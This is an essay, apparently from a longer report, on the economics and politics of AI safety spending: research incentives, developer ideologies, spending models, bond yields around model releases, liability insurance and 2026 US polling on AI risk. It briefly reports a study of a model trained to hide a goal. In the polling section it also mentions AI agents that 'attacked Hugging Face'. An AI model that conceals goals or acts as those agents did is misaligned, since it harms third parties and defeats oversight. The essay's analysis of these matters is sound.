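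Company interests may also affect which safety problems get studied. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams examined safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies had published a good deal on learning from human feedback, which also makes chatbots more pleasant to use. They had published little or nothing on how groups of AI systems might fail together, or on "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. Delaney and colleagues did not expect the companies to gain much more incentive to study these topics.

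That forecast was too pessimistic, at least for model organisms. In 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which it trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams of researchers to discover it. Three succeeded. Incentives did not stop the company from doing this research, perhaps because some of its staff cared about the subject, or because a company that plans to sell powerful models will eventually need methods for finding hidden goals.

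### From economic power to culture

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) predicts that companies will gain far more influence over ideas as AI replaces human workers. Companies that profit from the replacement will have a reason to spend some of the money on persuading voters and governments to accept it. If they succeed, they will earn more and can then spend more on persuasion. The paper compares this with the tobacco industry, which used its wealth for decades to influence state policy and public attitudes.

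The tobacco industry's success was temporary, however. In 1965, the year after the US Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer, about 42 per cent of American adults smoked. By 2022 about 12 per cent did. The companies remained rich throughout, so their money seems to have delayed an unwelcome idea without stopping it. The delay of several decades still led to millions of deaths, and a similar delay might do even more harm with AI.

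Kulveit and colleagues also give a reason the future might be worse than the past. They treat beliefs and customs as variants that spread or die out, a little like genes. Some spread because they are useful, such as recipes and currencies, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. Until now, harmful beliefs have needed living people to hold them and pass them on, and societies that adopted very destructive ones tended to lose out to their neighbours, which roughly limited the damage. If AI systems produce and pass on much of a society's culture, a belief could spread widely even while it ruined the people who held it.

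This is a forecast, and the paper does not measure how strong any of these effects are. It also describes influence in the other direction, where cultural movements have pushed through economic changes and governments have used their control over information to justify seizing property. The paper's main point is that such influence can serve bad ends as easily as good ones, so one shouldn't count on culture to correct the economy.

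O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, put more of the blame on the economic system. They argue that advanced AI is much more dangerous in an economy whose goal is endless growth, because competition and profit reward speed over safety. They would replace that goal with "enough for all" within environmental limits. They also blame effective accelerationism, an ideology whose supporters want fast, unrestricted technological progress guided by markets. If this ideology has an influence of its own, changing people's minds might help even without changing the economy.

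The Soviet Union had no shareholders, but it ran Chernobyl-type reactors without full containment buildings and kept a large, secret germ weapons programme. Abolishing private profit clearly doesn't make a state careful. O'Neill and colleagues could fairly answer that Soviet planners were also obsessed with growth.

AI also fits poorly with Marx's remark that mankind sets itself only tasks it can solve. Jack Good described an intelligence explosion in the 1960s, and sixty years later O'Neill and colleagues still describe the problem of aligning AI with human values as unsolved. People can evidently recognise a problem long before they know whether they can solve it, so it would be dangerous to rely on the argument that the means of solving this one were "in the course of formation" all along because computers already existed.

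### Why some beliefs appeal to people who build AI

Jan Kulveit, a lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, has also examined beliefs inside the AI industry. His essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* tries to explain the appeal of successionism, the view that AI replacing humanity would be good, heroic or inevitable. The computer scientist Hans Moravec, for example, called future machines our "mind children".

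Kulveit starts from a conflict that many developers face. They know the argument that humans might lose control of much more intelligent machines, they are helping to build such machines, and they want to think of themselves as good people. It is also sad to imagine becoming obsolete and frightening to imagine extinction. Any belief that eases this discomfort has an advantage in spreading. Successionism eases it very thoroughly by treating the feared outcome as an achievement.

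Most developers don't go so far. Kulveit lists more common ways of easing the conflict, such as thinking that it is better for responsible people to build AI first, that making AI safer requires working at the frontier, or that the risk isn't very high. Only the last involves denying the danger. Based on Caplan's idea of rational irrationality, we would expect comforting beliefs about the size of the risk, but these developers can take comfort in a belief about their own role instead.

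Successionist views spread mostly through selection among existing ideas. Kulveit thinks people seldom invent such views from nothing. Instead, they recombine ideas and attitudes already around them, including the belief that progress is always good, guilt about how humans treat animals, and opposition to racism, which some successionists extend to prejudice against machines. Believers gain mostly peace of mind, which Weber would have called an ideal interest rather than a material one. Their salaries matter too, since an engineer who could easily afford to leave would have less to justify to themselves.

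The essay offers examples but no survey, though it makes a testable prediction. The discomfort should be greatest among people who work closest to advanced AI and increase as the technology improves. Comforting beliefs should be more common among engineers who train the largest models than among equally knowledgeable engineers elsewhere, and should become more common after someone takes such a job. If people held the same views before they were hired, the companies would merely have attracted those who already felt comfortable.

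Existing surveys can't distinguish between these possibilities. In a 2023 survey that O'Neill and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of computer scientists gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Many people in the field evidently haven't convinced themselves that there is no danger, but the survey covered academics as well as company staff.

### Convenient beliefs can be true

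A belief that developers find comforting can still be true. Rejecting it because it is comforting would be what philosophers call the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief by where it came from instead of by the evidence for it. For example, a landlord saves money by believing that his building is safe, but it may well be safe, and one would have to inspect the wiring to find out.

When people have a convenient motive for holding an opinion, others can learn less from it, as with companies' warnings about their own products. If someone would be equally likely to hold an opinion whether it was true or false, the fact that they hold it is not evidence for or against it.

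In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on whether passive smoking damages health. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that it was harmless, compared with only 10 of the other 75. If industry-linked authors would have called it harmless 94 per cent of the time whatever the truth, a reader who thought there was an 80 per cent chance that it was harmful should still have thought so after reading one of their reviews. Raising that figure to 90 per cent because the author was biased would have been a mistake. The evidence against the industry's conclusion was that non-smokers who lived with smokers got more lung cancer.

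The same caution applies to people who warn about AI, since predicting doom can also be satisfying and some of them earn a living from it. If a comforting motive were enough to refute a belief, one could refute both sides of the argument about AI risk without examining any AI systems. Marx's own views would be open to the same objection. He ended his preface by insisting that they were "the outcome of conscientious research", however little they suited the ruling classes, and he plainly expected readers to judge them on that basis.

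Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he argues for that separately from his account of how the comfort it offers helps it spread. He writes that most people want their children to inherit the future, and that nobody alive has the right to decide on extinction for all future generations. He also argues that humans understand consciousness and value so poorly that they might destroy something irreplaceable without knowing it.

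## Whether short time horizons explain low spending on AI safety

A society might spend little on AI safety because its members are impatient and give too little weight to harm years away. Or they might take the harm seriously, but each prefer that somebody else pay to prevent it. The first problem may require institutions that plan further ahead than individuals do, while the second may require only a compulsory tax. One can separate the two explanations by working out how much selfish people with ordinary patience would spend if they knew that everyone else would pay too.

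### What selfish people would pay

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones attempted this calculation. He started from the value of about $10 million that American government agencies put on a life when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Economists usually estimate such values from how people trade money against small risks. For example, if 10,000 workers each require an extra $1,000 to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal accident, together they require $10 million for one expected death.

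By the same arithmetic, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to an average American (0.01 × $10 million). That is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000), but the payment protects decades of life. Spread over twenty years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or nearly 6 per cent of GDP per person, which Jones rounds down to 5 per cent. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

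Jones compares spending on AI safety with the response to Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent, although he doesn't think anyone knows whether that was the right amount. The comparison can't show whether impatience or free-riding holds back spending on AI safety, because the pandemic differed from AI risk in both respects. The virus was an immediate danger, and people who stayed at home protected themselves, whereas people who pay for AI safety research get no more protection from it than those who don't.

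The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the risk completely. How much people should actually spend depends on how much risk each dollar removes, so Jones built a model in which a typical person divides their income between consumption and safety for about ten years. At the end of that time a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The best share of income to spend on safety, s, satisfies

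s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here δ is the risk of extinction, V is the value of the rest of a person's life as a multiple of their yearly consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when everyone spends 1 per cent more. Jones suggests 1 per cent for δ, 180 for V and 0.01 for η, which gives about 1.8 per cent of GDP.

Jones's more detailed baseline case assumes that the risk is 1 per cent, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best level of spending is then 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of a life. The best level averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations and zero in 33 per cent, mostly those in which the risk was small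 or spending did little to reduce it.

These percentages, from a draft of January 2025, look too high by Jones's own reasoning. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost each person about $134,000. Removing the whole risk is worth only $100,000 to that person, and in this case spending can remove at most half of it. The cause seems to be that the draft measures the value of a life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as one. Correcting this divides the ratio of benefits to costs by ten, and the baseline case then supports no spending.

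However, the baseline is also very pessimistic about how much spending can reduce the risk. It assumes that Americans would have to spend about $29 trillion to lower it from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. The first few billion dollars of a research programme would probably achieve far more per dollar, because researchers can start with the most promising projects.

A simpler test uses only the $10 million value of a life. Spending 1 per cent of GDP on safety work for ten years would cost $2.9 trillion, or $8,500 per American. That is worth paying if it reduces each person's chance of dying by at least 0.085 percentage points, for example from 1 per cent to 0.915 per cent. Nobody knows whether the work would do that, but it's not unreasonable to hope so.

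All these calculations assume that everyone pays. Suppose 340 million Americans each contribute $8,500, and the risk falls by 0.1 percentage points. Each gains protection worth $10,000, so even a selfish person should vote for the plan. But if one person contributes alone, their $8,500 buys one 340-millionth of that protection, worth about three-thousandths of a cent. Being more patient would not solve this collective action problem, because the payer's benefit would be just as small if it arrived tomorrow.

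### How much people spend now

Nobody publishes full accounts of spending on AI safety, and companies disagree about what to include. One company may count training a chatbot not to insult customers as safety, while another counts it as product development. According to 80,000 Hours, a few thousand people work on the most important risks from advanced AI. If there are 5,000 of them and each costs $500,000 a year, including computing power, a rough upper estimate of spending is $2.5 billion a year. That is less than 0.01 per cent of American GDP. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be less than 0.1 per cent.

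Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital investments in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI. That is about 160 times the estimate for safety spending and about 1.4 per cent of American GDP. When companies expect to own what the money produces, they can evidently raise it on the scale Jones has in mind.

The ratio alone doesn't prove neglect. A town may spend a hundred times as much on building a bridge as on inspecting it, and still inspect it enough. The effect of additional safety spending matters more. Another $2.5 billion a year for ten years would cost each American about $74 in total. If a life is valued at $10 million, this is worth paying even to lower each person's risk of death from 1 per cent to 0.999 per cent. The extra money might not achieve that if there were no qualified people to fund, but otherwise selfish Americans should want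 considerably more safety work than they have.

### How impatient people would have to be

Impatience could still explain low spending if people discounted the future steeply enough. Macroeconomists usually assume a discount rate of about 5 per cent a year. Rates are much higher in experiments that offer people a choice between money now and more later, averaging about 33 per cent in one review. The results vary widely with the setting. For example, people seem to be more patient when surrounded by natural landscapes than by city streets.

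The table shows what removing a future 1 per cent risk of death is worth today, if removing it would be worth $100,000 when the risk arrives.

| Yearly discount rate | Harm in 10 years | Harm in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | $90,500 | $60,800 |
| 5 per cent | $61,400 | $8,700 |
| 33 per cent | $5,800 | 6 cents |

Even at a discount rate of 33 per cent a year, a selfish person would pay $5,800 to remove a risk ten years away, or $580 to remove a tenth of it. Impatience is therefore a much weaker explanation for current spending of about $7 a year per American than the fact that nobody can buy this protection alone.

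Impatience explains low spending much better if people think the danger is fifty years away, since anyone with an annual discount rate of 33 per cent would then ignore it. But few people are that impatient about everything. At that rate, $1,000 in thirty years is worth only 19 cents today, and nobody who felt that way would save for a pension. People who discount the future at ordinary rates and still ignore AI risk may not believe that advanced AI is coming soon. In that case, any mistake they are making is about the technology rather than how much the future matters.

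### Whether fear of extinction makes people impatient

Expecting a catastrophe might also make people more impatient. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that the more people fear extinction, the less reason they have to invest in preventing it.

Their argument begins with two risks. Let m be the chance that a particular person dies this year from an ordinary cause, such as heart disease, and let M be the chance that humanity goes extinct this year. To enjoy something next year, the person has to escape both, which has a probability of

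(1 − m)(1 − M).

This is a discount factor, the number that multiplies the value of a benefit once for each year of delay. Purely selfish people don't care which of the two risks kills them, so a rise in either makes them equally impatient.

For people who care about their descendants, the ordinary risk of death, m, differs from the risk of extinction, M, because extinction would also kill their descendants. If people value their descendants' enjoyment as much as their own, and births exactly replace deaths, m drops out and the discount factor is 1 − M.

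If M is 0.1 per cent, a benefit fifty years away keeps about 95 per cent of its value (0.999 to the power of 50). If M is 1 per cent, it keeps only about 60.5 per cent. Someone who came to believe the higher figure would therefore have less reason to plant oaks, build sea walls or pay for research that takes decades. Growiec and Prettner think this helps to explain why societies spend too little on preventing climate change, pandemics and AI disasters.

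Even an extremely gloomy forecast of extinction has a fairly small effect on the discount rate. An extinction risk of 1 per cent a year, which implies a 40 per cent chance of extinction within fifty years, adds only about one percentage point to the 5 per cent rate that economists commonly assume.

A bigger problem is that M, the risk of extinction, is fixed in this model, so spending can't reduce it. That makes sense for a sea wall, but safety research is supposed to reduce the risk of extinction, and it can reduce a large risk by more than a small one.

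Suppose a safety programme removes a tenth of this year's extinction risk but leaves the risk in later years unchanged. If the annual risk, M, is 1 per cent, the programme is ten times as likely to save humanity as it would be if M were 0.1 per cent. But the future it saves lasts about 100 years on average instead of 1,000. If people have no other reason to be impatient, these effects cancel out. The programme is worth 0.1 × M × (1/M), or a tenth of a year of human life continuing as it is now, whatever the risk.

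Most people do have other reasons to be impatient. With an ordinary discount rate of r, the programme is worth

0.1 × M / (M + r)

years. If r is 5 per cent, that is about 0.7 days when M is 0.1 per cent and about 6 days when M is 1 per cent. The greater danger makes prevention more than eight times as valuable, which is the opposite of the paradox.

Growiec and Prettner allow for this in their discussion, where they write that the "only exception" would be if people believed that an intervention would lower the risk, since they could then approve it and become more patient at the same time. But this exception covers almost every serious proposal for making AI safer. The model is more convincing for people who think nothing will work, because they do have a reason to enjoy the present.

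Fear of extinction also can't explain the behaviour of people who deny the danger. Growiec and Prettner say that politicians mostly act as if M were close to zero, perhaps because extinction has never happened before. If they are right, that fear can't be what makes those politicians impatient.

### Why patient people might take the risk

Patience doesn't always make people more careful. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) asked how much extinction risk a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would accept for much faster economic growth. (P(doom) is a common name for the probability that AI causes human extinction.) They assumed the economy would grow 1.75 per cent a year without AI that takes over most work and decisions. Growth might reach 30 per cent with such AI, but a badly designed system might also kill everyone at once.

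The risk of extinction the planner would accept depends heavily on how much people benefit from becoming richer when they are already rich. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the planner would accept a 45 per cent chance of extinction if every doubling of wealth improved people's lives by the same amount, however rich they were. If extra wealth mattered somewhat less to the rich than that, as most of the evidence on individuals suggests, the planner would accept only about 0.28 per cent. (The paper's text gives 0.0028 per cent, but its table shows that the decimal point is misplaced.) Under a still more cautious assumption, the figure falls to about 0.001 per cent.

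Impatience changes these results much less. In the middle case, increasing the discount rate from 0.2 per cent to 5 per cent raises the acceptable risk only from 0.08 to 0.28 per cent. When every doubling of wealth is equally good, impatience makes the planner more cautious. The planner would accept an 88 per cent chance of extinction at a discount rate of 0.2 per cent, but only a 34 per cent chance at 5 per cent, because a patient planner cares more about the centuries of abundance that might follow.

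The discount rate matters far more if extinction would come later. Suppose AI brings growth of 30 per cent and is then certain to kill everyone on a known date. In the middle case, a planner with a discount rate of 5 per cent would accept this if the date was at least 118 years away. At 0.2 per cent, the date would have to be more than 3,500 years away. Short time horizons could therefore lead a society to accept extinction in the distant future, but they do little to explain why it would accept extinction soon.

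No such planner exists. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the decision, and they think such people are unusually willing to risk extinction. They infer this from the leaders' public appearances and careers, which is weak evidence. If Growiec and Prettner are right, a reckless decision could come from people who think a great deal about the distant future and are attracted to the future they imagine.

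### What interest rates reveal about investors

Investors put money on their beliefs about the future, so their trades provide a test of whether they consider AI's long-term effects. If investors cared only about the next few months, news about AI should hardly affect the price of a bond that pays out in thirty years.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that if investors expected advanced AI, long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would rise, whether they expected abundance or extinction. A twenty-five-year-old student has little reason to save if they are sure they will be rich at forty, and even less if they are sure they will be dead. If many people save less, governments and companies have to offer higher interest to borrow.

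A standard formula puts the two cases together. The real interest rate is roughly

r = ρ + M + θg,

where ρ is ordinary impatience, M is the yearly risk of extinction, g is expected growth, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If ρ is 1 per cent, θ is 1, growth is 2 per cent and there is no extinction risk, the interest rate is 3 per cent. Raising expected growth to 30 per cent, the level at which Chow and colleagues call AI's effect transformative, would push it to 31 per cent. A yearly extinction risk of 5 per cent would push it to 8 per cent instead.

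Chow and colleagues found that real interest rates were higher when people expected faster growth. They used inflation-protected bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and inflation forecasts for 89 countries. In an earlier forum post, they had noted that real interest rates over thirty to fifty years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or investors were badly underestimating it.

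Low interest rates are hard to interpret alone because so many other things affect them. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, therefore looked at how rates changed around particular events. In a version updated in July 2026, they studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. They measured yields on American government bonds, meaning the yearly return a buyer gets by holding a bond until it pays out.

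Yields fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. Falls as large as the real ones were rare, especially for bonds maturing in five years or more, though the evidence was weaker over twelve weeks than over six.

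They also used forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. After 17 of the releases, forecasters expected general AI sooner than before, and yields fell noticeably. Yields hardly changed after the other 13, when forecasters expected it later.

Investors thus seem to have responded to AI progress in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues predicted. In a simple model, each release would mean that investors lowered their forecast of yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to nearly 3 percentage points. It would be strange if faster AI progress than investors expected made them that much less worried about extinction. Andrews and Farboodi call the numbers surprisingly large and discuss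 other explanations, such as AI making wealthy people richer and those people saving much of the gain.

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that the result depended on the choice of models. Almost all the models in the original study were closed, meaning the company keeps the trained system on its own computers. Björkegren added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open releases. Yields on thirty-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points after closed releases but rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points after open ones. The overall effect was too small to distinguish easily from zero.

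The original study implied that releases in 2023 and 2024 had lowered long-term yields by a total of 1.5 percentage points, when yields averaged about 4.25 per cent. Most of that drop disappears when open models are included. Investors may think that open models spread the gains more widely or lead more companies to borrow, but Björkegren can't tell which explanation is right. Andrews and Farboodi report that their own results are similar when they add models from Meta and DeepSeek, two companies that released open models, so the disagreement is unsettled.

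Economic models also give conflicting predictions about how advanced AI would affect interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect AI to take over their jobs and the richest people to control most of that AI. Each household tries to get richer before this happens, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 per cent. In Maresca's later model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), interest rates fall almost to zero even though growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent. If advanced AI could push interest rates either way, we can't infer from their level how worried investors are. The movements around releases are still some evidence that people who trade thirty-year bonds pay attention to AI.

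### Investors who plan for decades

Spending on data centres is stronger evidence against the idea that investors are simply short-termist. A company that builds a data centre pays for land, power lines and chips long before it has earned all the money back from customers. The chips may need replacing within several years, but the buildings and grid connections can last for decades. An investor who cared only about this year's profits would want the company to pay out the cash instead.

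If impatience were the main reason companies spent too little on safety, it should also discourage them from building data centres, since both cost money now and bring benefits later. The difference is that shareholders own the future profits from a data centre, while most of the people a safety measure protects pay the company nothing.

The law makes this difference larger by limiting how much a company can lose. Suppose an AI company worth $500 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so society would gain from a $20 billion safety measure that removed the risk. But the company can lose no more than the $500 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion. Its shareholders would be better off without the safety measure, even if they were perfectly patient. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when it could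 not pay for the harm it might cause.

Foresight can lead people to put more money into AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) describes investors who fear that AI will take their income and who buy shares in AI companies as protection, because the shares would rise when their wages fell. In the model, a 1 per cent yearly chance of such an upheaval makes AI shares roughly twice as expensive as other shares per dollar of dividends. AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline, and it contains no evidence about why real investors buy these shares. But the reasoning is sound for an individual worker, who can't stop AI alone and can still buy some protection against it. If millions of workers do the same, AI companies can raise money more cheaply and build faster.

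The households in Maresca's model are in a similar position. They all save more to get ahead of one another, so none gets ahead and all have less to spend. They think carefully about advanced AI, perhaps years before it arrives, but do nothing to make it safer.

Some people in the industry may still be short-termist. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists overconfident founders and a race for market share among the reasons AI companies may take too little care. A founder who fears going bankrupt next year may cut a safety project that would pay for itself in five years. Trout also notes that safety research is expensive at the start and that competitors can copy much of it, so even a patient company would leave some of the work to others.

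### Whether insurance could bring future costs forward

If companies ignore harms that they will never have to pay for, one remedy is insurance, because insurers charge for a disaster before it happens. Suppose an AI company has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that costs $100 billion. A fair premium would be $100 million a year, plus the insurer's expenses. If better security halved the risk, the premium should fall by $50 million, so even a company with no special concern for the future would have a reason to spend up to that much on security this year.

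Insurance can also make people careless, a problem economists call moral hazard. A driver who knows the insurer will pay for every dent may park less carefully. Insurers try to prevent this by making customers pay part of each loss, inspecting their premises, charging careless customers more and refusing claims from those who break the rules. Some have also funded research into safer technology and lobbied for stricter laws. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when these efforts outweigh the carelessness it encourages.

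Insurers have a mixed record on safety. Trout cites cases in which they enforced safety codes and spread good practices, but also cases in which they charged too little to win customers, or encouraged companies to meet requirements only on paper and hide information. AI insurers could easily make the same mistakes. An insurer competing for a large AI company's business may not want to ask awkward questions about the company's models.

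Trout thinks insurance would be most useful for rare, catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a company's customers, because the fear of losing sales does little to prevent them. Yet insurance policies typically exclude such catastrophes, and Trout doubts that insurers would start covering them without government action.

The proposed solution is a narrow legal requirement that the largest AI developers insure themselves against catastrophic risks, preferably through a single specialised insurer that they own jointly. Each company would then have a financial reason to watch the others, because an accident at one would cost them all. A company could not meet the requirement with an insurer that it owned alone, since it could then set its own premium and inspect itself. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although that company did not fund the research.

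An insurance requirement would only work if the law made AI companies liable for the harm, because otherwise there would be nothing to insure. The insurer would also need enough money to pay. If it could pay out no more than $50 billion, it would have little reason to charge for damage above that amount, and almost all of the loss from a $10 trillion disaster would fall on others. Insurers also prefer to set prices from past losses, and there are none from advanced AI escaping human control.

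Insurance doesn't work directly for extinction, because nobody would be left to claim and a profit-seeking insurer could therefore ignore the risk when setting premiums. It might still help indirectly if precautions against a $50 billion accident also made extinction less likely. A tax avoids the problem because a government can collect it without waiting for a claim. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax the chips that companies use to train AI and spend the money on safety research. A 1 per cent tax on $400 billion of investment would raise $4 billion a year, more than the estimated total spending on AI safety today.

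## How much attention the public pays to AI risk

Governments seldom tax a large industry or make it buy insurance unless many voters want them to, and the argument from incentives predicts that few voters will. American polls from 2026 fit that prediction badly on concern (how worried people say they are when asked) but much better on salience (where they rank the danger among other issues).

### What people say when asked about AI

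Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37 per cent in November 2021, 38 per cent in December 2022 and 52 per cent in August 2023. Between December 2022 and August 2023, ChatGPT became famous and hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, so it is hard to say which alarmed people more. The share has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since then, including in the survey of 22–28 June 2026, although AI improved greatly over those three years.

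People's feelings about AI can grow stronger without changing Pew's percentages, since someone who goes from uneasy to furious gives the same answer both times. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 63 per cent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), the share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026.

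None of these questions mentions extinction or loss of control, and many people are probably thinking about jobs when they answer. In June, 71 per cent of respondents told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next twenty years, up from 64 per cent in 2024.

In an online survey of 8,559 people from 22–25 January 2026, 69 per cent said AI that "became more intelligent than humans" would be mostly harmful to people, and 17 per cent said it would be mostly beneficial. Blue Rose Research, a firm that works for Democrats, included the survey in its presentation *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*.

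Small changes in the wording of a survey question can greatly change the answers. When Blue Rose Research asked about the "long-term impact" of AI on society as a whole, pessimists outnumbered optimists by 39 to 18 per cent, but when it asked about the "future development" of AI, optimists led by 44 to 41 per cent. In a survey of 6,594 people on 11 March, 56 per cent were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year, but only 52 per cent were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job for any reason in that time. The first figure should be smaller, because losing a job to AI is only one way of losing a job. The mention of AI probably made some people worry about something they hadn't been thinking about.

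Pollsters asked about extinction more directly in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and the Anthropic researcher's resignation had reached a mass audience. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,202 adults on 24–27 September and found that 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Only 11 per cent were not concerned at all. Eighty-six per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The question did include a drawback, though one that most respondents would hardly notice in their own lives.

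The 73 per cent who were concerned about survival don't all fear the same thing. When Quinnipiac University Poll also asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. A large minority therefore worry more about losing control of AI than about its misuse by terrorists, criminals or governments.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reported that most Americans wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, and worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September and found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8 per cent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

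Most of the concern that pollsters measured in September was already there in the spring. The 64 per cent in September is higher than the 57 per cent who told Blue Rose Research in January that AI was moving too fast, but this doesn't show that the events of the summer frightened people, because 15 per cent of the January respondents answered "not sure", while almost everyone in September gave an opinion. Among people with an opinion, the share saying "too fast" was 67 per cent in January and 65 per cent in September. Quinnipiac University Poll likewise found little change since March in the share of people who expected AI to do them more harm than good, which was 53 per cent.

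### Where AI ranks among other issues

Blue Rose Research reported early in 2026 that AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue over the past year. Other pollsters have measured salience differently. Gallup (2026) asks an open-ended question every month: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll by the magazine The Argument in which voters listed their top two issues. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports two October surveys that asked about each issue in turn.

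| Question | Dates in 2026 and sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem, with no list (Gallup) | 1–19 July, 1,200 adults | Under 0.5 per cent named computers or technology |
| Two top issues (Jain) | 29 May–3 June, 3,008 registered voters | 6 per cent listed AI |
| Issues among the most important to their vote (AP-NORC, in EconoTimes) | 8–12 October, 1,119 adults | 35 per cent included AI |
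| Importance of each issue to their vote for Congress (Gallup, in EconoTimes) | 1–19 October, registered voters | 30 per cent called data-centre construction "extremely important" |

AI's salience was 6 per cent in a June survey and 35 per cent in an October survey, but these figures don't show a rise, because more people mention AI when a question makes it easier to do so. People in the October survey could call many issues important, and AI came well behind the economy (85 per cent), the cost of living (84 per cent), health care (69 per cent) and the war with Iran (64 per cent). Even so, 35 per cent is a lot for an issue that hardly featured in earlier elections.

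Gallup's October list was similar. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war came top. Forty-seven per cent of voters called Iran extremely important. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) gives 50 per cent each for the economy and health care. Data centres were at 30 per cent, but voters who care about them may be thinking of noise or electricity bills rather than human extinction.

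On Gallup's open question, the hardest test of public attention, the share of people who named the advance of computers or technology never exceeded 1 per cent from January to July, and it was below half a per cent in six of the seven months. In July, fewer than about six of the 1,200 people interviewed named it, while 28 per cent named the government or poor leadership.

But several dangers that governments spend heavily on did no better. In July, only 1 per cent of respondents named the environment, pollution or climate change, and 1 per cent named terrorism. Weak military defence and diseases each got less than half a per cent, even though the country spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on its armed forces and has a large public agency for disease control. People may not name a danger because they think somebody is already dealing with it. A low score therefore doesn't show that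 society has neglected a danger, but it does suggest that few voters will punish a politician who neglects it.

In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the November elections. Ninety-three per cent chose inflation and the cost of living, while 6 per cent chose AI or data centres.

### People who expect extinction and rank AI low

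The poll Jain describes is especially useful because it measured both belief in AI risk and the priority given to AI among the same people. Twenty-seven per cent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 25 per cent of voters thought so but did not rank AI among their top two issues.

Believing that AI would probably kill everyone made very little difference to whether a voter treated it as a top issue. About 6 per cent of voters put AI in their top two issues, and about 4 per cent did so without expecting extinction, which leaves about 2 per cent who both expected extinction and listed AI. That is roughly 7 per cent of the voters who expected extinction (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5.5 per cent of those who did not (4 ÷ 73). The percentages are rounded, so the true gap could be somewhat larger or nothing at all.

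One explanation is that many of these voters don't believe in the risk of extinction in the way they believe that petrol is expensive. It may be one of the beliefs Caplan describes, which people can get wrong with little effect on their own lives. The question also gave no time frame, and someone who expects extinction in three hundred years can reasonably worry more about the rent.

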